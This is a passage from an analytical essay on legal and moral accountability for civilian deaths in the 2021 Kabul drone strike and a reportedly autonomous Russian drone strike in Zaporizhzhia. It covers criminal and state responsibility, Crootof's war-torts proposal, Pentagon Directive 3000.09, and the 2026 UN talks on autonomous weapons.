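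### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

Three days before the Kabul strike, an Islamic State suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. US intelligence expected another attack and linked it to a white Toyota Corolla. A strike cell, the team that gathers the intelligence and directs the drones, picked out such a car and followed it for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was running errands for the California-based food charity that employed him.

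| What the strike cell saw | How it read this | The likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The car stopped at a suspect address. | A visit to an Islamic State safe house | Ahmadi was at the home of the charity's country director. |
| Someone handed over a bag. | Explosives, as in the airport attack | The bag held a laptop. |
| Men loaded heavy containers. | More explosives | Ahmadi was taking water home to his family. |
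| A second blast followed the missile. | Proof that the car had carried a bomb | A propane tank behind the car caught fire. |

The Reaper fired one Hellfire missile as Ahmadi reached his family's courtyard. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called the strike "righteous" three days later. The New York Times then published security-camera footage and interviews that contradicted the military's account. On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed US Central Command, admitted that the strike was a tragic mistake and that the dead were unlikely to have had any connection with Islamic State.

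The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, presented the official review that November. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The drone's video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but he thought this was easy to miss in real time. He found no violation of the law, including the law of war.

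White Corollas are very common in Kabul, so the original clue was much weaker than it looked. Suppose 1,000 of them were on the road and one carried a bomb. Suppose also that a day of surveillance would make 90% of bombers look suspicious but only 1% of innocent drivers (all invented figures). About ten innocent drivers would then look suspicious, and the chance that any one suspicious car was the right one would be:

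*0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 9.99) ≈ 8%*

Several independent clues would raise that figure quickly. But the strike cell's belief that Ahmadi had visited a safe house influenced how it judged the bag and the containers, so these later clues added much less than they seemed to.

The crew had far more time than the pilots in the civil accidents, and the drone obeyed every command. Not firing would have saved the family, but that intervention failed at the understanding step. CNN reported that the CIA warned the military about civilians in the area, possibly including children, but the warning came seconds before the missile hit, too late to help.

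Said recommended giving someone in the strike cell the job of challenging the prevailing view. This is a better remedy than adding another observer, because the several people already watching shared the same mistaken belief.

#### No discipline and an unkept promise

Said left decisions about discipline to the commanders. The generals in charge of Central Command and Special Operations Command recommended none, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice in December 2021. The Pentagon's spokesman said the strike resulted from a breakdown in process, not from negligence or misconduct.

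The military has been stricter after other mistakes. In October 2015, the crew of an AC-130 gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon gave 16 service members administrative punishments, such as reprimands and removal from command, but brought no criminal charges.

It was arguably reasonable not to punish the people in the Kabul strike cell, because they believed a bombing was imminent and the procedures gave nobody the task of questioning the target. But that defence shifts responsibility to the people who designed the procedures, and they were not punished either. This was not one of Elish's moral crumple zones, because the military protected its operators as well as itself, leaving the victims to bear the consequences of the mistake.

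In October 2021, the Pentagon offered the relatives condolence payments and help to move to the United States. It called the payments *ex gratia*, meaning voluntary and made without admitting a legal duty. A year after the strike, the relatives' lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union were still pressing the government to keep both promises. The Kunduz payments, $6,000 for a death and $3,000 for an injury, give an idea of the usual scale.

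### The drone without an antenna in Zaporizhzhia

The weapon that hit Zaporizhzhia was a Molniya, a cheap Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, it chose its exact target itself. It crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) names the men as Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

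Ukrainian air defence commanders and a forensic team concluded that the drone was autonomous. Their evidence is stronger on some points than on others:

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The drone carried a computer capable of recognising objects. | Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in wreckage from this and other attacks. Nvidia identified the model from newspaper photographs of two recovered drones. | Strong |
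| No ground operator was steering it. | The drones had no radio antennas. | Fairly strong, although a drone that flies to fixed coordinates or trails a fibre-optic cable needs no control antenna either |
| It selected its own target. | Ukrainian officials say they read the unencrypted code and saw which objects it was trained to attack. | Plausible, but it depends on officials from one side of the war |
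| It was aiming at propane tanks. | Tanks were among those objects. | An inference, since the drone never reached them |

Nvidia confirmed the computer's identity but did not confirm what it did. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and DroneXL both relied on the New York Times, so neither provides independent confirmation. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Software probably controlled the final approach, but an independent examination of the code would provide much stronger evidence.

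It is less clear whether the software's choice of target killed anyone. DroneXL reports that the drone failed to get around an apartment building and exploded near people who were sheltering. A drone programmed with fixed coordinates could have hit the same building. People had already put civilians in danger by deciding to send an explosive to a petrol station in a city.

The lack of a radio link removed one chance to prevent the deaths. The city is about 14 kilometres from the front. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, a drone needs more than eight minutes to cover that distance, which would give a ground operator with a working camera feed time to see people and call off the attack. But there are strong military reasons to do without a link. It can be jammed, and Kramer notes that drone pilots have become prime targets themselves.

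Kramer also reports the opposite argument, that armed forces should have to put AI in their weapons because a bomb that can recognise its surroundings is safer than one that cannot. This could be true of a weapon trained to break off an attack when it detects civilians. The Molniya was reportedly trained to recognise landmarks for navigation and objects to attack. Such training makes a weapon more accurate but does not teach it when to break off an attack.

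### Why crews are seldom convicted

The International Criminal Court (ICC) normally requires proof of intent and knowledge. It is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch one knowing that the harm to civilians will clearly be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Someone who honestly mistakes an aid worker for a bomber does not intend to attack a civilian, even if the mistake was careless. Under the court's statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent.

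Some courts have accepted slightly less. In the case of a general who had besieged Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness towards civilians could be enough. A Kabul crew member might meet that test, but only if they noticed the child and fired anyway.

Ordinary criminal law punishes carelessness more readily than the law of war does. Arizona prosecutors could charge Rafaela Vasquez with negligent homicide, but there is no general war crime of negligently killing a civilian. US military law does punish negligent failure to perform a duty, so the Pentagon could have considered that charge after the Kabul strike if it had found negligence.

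The threshold for criminal responsibility is high because crews decide under threat and with poor information. If every serious mistake could lead to a prison sentence, they might hesitate when a delay would get people killed. But the high threshold also means that a court can find nobody criminally responsible for an attack, even when a long series of avoidable errors led to it.

A criminal court also has to take the case. Because Afghanistan is a member of the ICC, the court had jurisdiction over war crimes committed there, including those by Americans. But in September 2021 its prosecutor announced that he would focus on crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State.

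Intentionally attacking a civilian object is a war crime. If the people who launched the drone at Zaporizhzhia knew that the petrol station had no military use, they had the required intent before the software did anything, so the software's choice of tank makes little difference to a prosecution. They could reply that the station supplied Ukrainian forces, which might make it a lawful target. An engineer who trained the software could say that he did not know where it would be used. The practical difficulty is identifying and arresting these people.

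Autonomy leaves a responsibility gap if a carefully tested drone sent to find military trucks instead bombs a school bus that nobody intended to attack.

#### The commander's responsibility

A commander who orders a war crime is guilty of it directly. Command responsibility covers commanders who did not give the order. Under the ICC's statute, a military commander is responsible if all of the following are true:

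1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, and did so because he or she failed to control them properly.
2. The commander knew about it or, in the circumstances, should have known.
3. He or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, punish it or report it for investigation.

Although "should have known" is close to a negligence standard, command responsibility requires that the commander's carelessness concern a crime by subordinates. If the Kabul crew committed no crime, their superiors cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one. A drone is not legally a subordinate, because it cannot have criminal intent. A commander who carelessly fields an unreliable autonomous weapon may therefore escape both forms of responsibility.

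The clearer solution would be to create an offence of recklessly deploying a weapon that the commander knows to be unreliable. Courts could instead stretch the rule by treating the weapon as a soldier, but that would be a poor solution because commanders supervise soldiers by training, ordering and punishing them, and only some of that applies to software.

Prosecutors often have a better case against senior officers when they can show a pattern. In March 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov, over a campaign of missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. One missile hitting a substation could be a mistake, but dozens are hard to explain that way. DroneXL cites the acting mayor of Zaporizhzhia, who counted 54 Russian drone attacks on the city's petrol stations in 24 days. A count like that could help prove that the July strike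 was deliberate, whether or not each drone selected its own tank.

### When the state has to pay

A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Under the general rules of international law, a state must make full reparation when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, and everything its armed forces do is attributable to it. The state cannot avoid responsibility by saying that software selected the target, because its forces chose to use the weapon.

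A breach does not always require intent. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. A court could find, without finding anyone guilty, that the strike cell in Kabul breached those duties, for example by failing to test its theory about the car. But Said found no violation of the law of war. By denying a breach, the US government also denied that it owed reparation, which left the family with an offer it could not enforce.

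Enforcement is the main weakness of state responsibility. Foreign courts generally cannot hear claims against a state for what its army does in war, and US courts have declined to review drone strikes. The Zaporizhzhia families can submit claims to the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023. The Register records losses from Russia's invasion but does not decide how much Russia owes and has no money to distribute.

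#### Crootof's "war torts"

The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a broader duty to pay in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016). A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon can sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and that criminal law is unsuited to such cases because it exists to condemn moral guilt. She would make the state strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons, so that victims would not have to prove a crime or find a guilty individual.

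In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof extended the idea to all weapons. States would have to pay for the civilian harm they cause in war, even when their attacks were lawful. This version would cover the Kabul strike, where a human chose the target and the official review found no violation. It resembles the strict liability of drone owners under section 76 of Britain's Civil Aviation Act.

Whether such a duty would change an army's behaviour depends on the size of the payments. Suppose a team that challenges every planned strike costs $2 million a year and prevents five civilian deaths in that time (invented figures). At the Kunduz rate of $6,000 per death, the army would save only $30,000 in payments, but at $1 million per death it would save $5 million, more than the team costs.

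One objection is that compensation could become a licence to kill, since a rich state might treat dead civilians as an operating cost. That danger is smaller if compensation supplements criminal law, as Crootof intends. Another objection is that a duty to pay for lawful attacks would reward an enemy that hides among civilians, by making every strike on it more expensive. A tribunal could divide the cost in such cases, but it would have to investigate during a war.

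The most serious problem is that the states most likely to owe money would have to agree to the scheme, and they have resisted much weaker commitments in the talks on autonomous weapons. Crootof's argument is still persuasive as a standard that governments could adopt voluntarily. For example, the US government could have paid the Ahmadi family within weeks without settling whether anyone broke the law.

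### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that someone is watching and can override.

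The directive does not say which levels of human judgment are appropriate. In a 2018 paper for the international talks, the US government said the word "appropriate" was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon, the mission and the surroundings. It added that human judgment does not require manual control. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then operates on its own, so the policy does not guarantee that a ground operator can intervene after launch.

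The procedures are more specific than the standard. Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. Developers must test it under realistic conditions. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

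If the US had wanted a drone like the Molniya, the directive would have required officials to examine how it recognised targets and how it behaved when it lost its way. That review is valuable, even though the directive's central phrase is vague. But the directive is departmental policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and victims cannot sue under it.

The Kabul strike literally met the directive's requirement for human judgment, since people selected the target and fired the missile. The directive can ensure that a person is able to decide, but not that they decide well. The Pentagon addressed the quality of decisions separately in August 2022, in a plan to reduce civilian harm that included measures against confirmation bias. In 2025, US newspapers reported that the Pentagon was moving to close the offices responsible for carrying out the plan.

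### The text that states agreed in Geneva

The international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument on these weapons. They officially adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, though the talks ran past midnight after the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for meetings that miss their deadline.

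The report is not binding. Its wording on the human role also changed late in the process:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law to comply with | International law, particularly the law of war | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethics | The chain of command had to give ethical considerations due regard. | States removed the reference. |
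| Design and development | The prohibitions and other measures applied here as well as to use. | States removed the references. |
| Responsibility | States and individuals stay responsible, because nobody can transfer responsibility to machines. | The text includes measures on responsibility and accountability. |

The wording in the table's left column comes from GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft. For the later text, the table relies on Turkey's statement a few hours before adoption; the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript that includes in den Bosch's presentation of the result; and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch also says that states cut references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and blames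 Russia and the US, among others, for weakening the text.

#### Why the order of the words mattered

Changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" means that the control no longer has to be human. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, shows how much this difference mattered to governments. Israel supported the change because the older phrase could be read to mean that a human must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. It wanted the wording to also cover judgment exercised through design, mission planning or the decision to activate the weapon. Greece preferred the older order but accepted the new one on the understanding that humans exercise the control.

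Singapore objected to a proposed requirement that humans remain able to act on their judgment throughout the operation. In air defence, it said, a missile may arrive within seconds, before anyone could intervene meaningfully. An exception for defensive weapons, like the one Amoroso and Tamburrini consider, would meet this objection, and the requirement would still apply to a drone that flies for several minutes towards a petrol station.

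The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that the law of war requires humans to control a weapon's *effects* in each attack, which means they must be able to anticipate and limit them. It did not insist on direct control of the weapon either. Its test is more useful than one based on the order of two nouns. A drone that nobody can recall might meet the ICRC's test over an empty sea but not in a city, where its effects are harder to anticipate and limit.

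The December draft already reflected part of this idea. It would have prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for states to restrict the targets, duration and area of each operation, and to ensure that either someone could deactivate the weapon in time or it could shut itself down. Because either option would be enough, a drone with no antenna could comply if it had a reliable automatic cut-off.

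#### Responsibility and training

Under the December draft, states were to operate these weapons within a responsible human chain of command, investigate incidents that might break the law of war, and suppress violations. The draft also called for understandable displays, clear instructions, and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. A separate provision dealt with automation bias. These measures could help keep ground operators from taking the blame for weapons they had no chance to understand.

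The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots supported the provisions but argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only if humans have meaningful control. Panama told the experts that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a violation. That is often true when assigning blame to individuals, but less true for states, which remain responsible for their armed forces however little control an individual had.

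Even "must", the strongest wording in the text, may add no new duty. Turkey stated for the record that the word only reflects obligations each state already has, and that references to control do not require a human to direct a weapon constantly.

#### Does the definition cover the Zaporizhzhia drone?

The text applies to systems that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks. In a United Nations transcript of the last session before adoption, in den Bosch explained how to treat targets that people have partly chosen in advance. A specific group of targets that military personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, is different from a class of objects within which the system chooses. The text covers weapons that choose within a class.

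The Molniya does not fit clearly into either category. Its training covered propane tanks in general, which are a class, but its users reportedly sent it to one petrol station, so Russia could argue that they had selected the few tanks there as a specific group. The better reading is that the definition covers the drone, because nobody had specified which object it should hit. Still, a state could use that argument to avoid the rules by giving a self-targeting weapon a narrow enough destination.

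The Kabul strike falls outside the definition because humans identified and selected the car. The ordinary law of war governed that attack and would still govern similar attacks under any treaty on autonomous weapons.

### Two more years to decide on a treaty

The experts' report went to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the experts will recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be binding.

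Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said they settled on "develop". This wording lets opponents argue later that they never agreed to work towards a treaty.

Most parties to the CCW support binding rules. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 CCW parties. That was 55% of the 128 parties reported in The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters of a treaty. But the CCW works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what all the others want.

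Austria spoke for many supporters when it said in September that another mandate only to discuss the problem would not settle any of the outstanding issues. It wanted negotiations based on the agreed elements, partly because different national interpretations could undermine international law. The new mandate to develop an instrument goes a little further than discussion, but it lacks the commitment to a treaty that Austria wanted.

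The ICRC also wants a binding treaty, and its demands go beyond the September text. Its working paper for the final expert session (ICRC, 2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target humans directly and limiting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missile launchers. A petrol station is normally civilian and can become a military target only through its use, purpose or location. The ICRC's rule would therefore prohibit an autonomous attack on one even if soldiers were refuelling there, because the circumstances could change before the drone arrived. An army could still attack the station if a human selected the target and the attack was otherwise lawful.

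Russia sees no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions. It told the conference's preparatory committee that existing law applies fully to these weapons, that human control is important, and that each state should decide what form the control takes. It also claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. If the Ukrainian account is accurate, the Zaporizhzhia strike gives reason to doubt that existing law and national discretion are enough. But a new treaty would not have helped much to prevent that strike either, since attacking a civilian petrol station is already illegal.

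The US, like Russia, prefers national guidelines, although its own policy formally includes human judgment. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that the US has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control". The US helped draft the 2019 principles, under which humans cannot delegate their responsibility to machines, but it wants flexibility in how people exercise judgment. Turkey went further and said that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

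Opponents reasonably argue that a detailed rule could become outdated or forbid useful defences, but their case against having any binding rule at all is weaker. A treaty could set a general test, such as the ICRC's control over effects, and leave the engineering to each state. It would give other governments a clear standard for judging an attack, and it could require records that show what a weapon's software was looking for. Without those records, investigators depend on finding an intact, unencrypted computer.

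The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the two-year mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports. The ICRC called the mandate a missed opportunity. If the experts cannot agree in 2028, supporters of a treaty could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus. They could then finish a treaty without Russia or the US, but neither country would have to obey it unless it joined.
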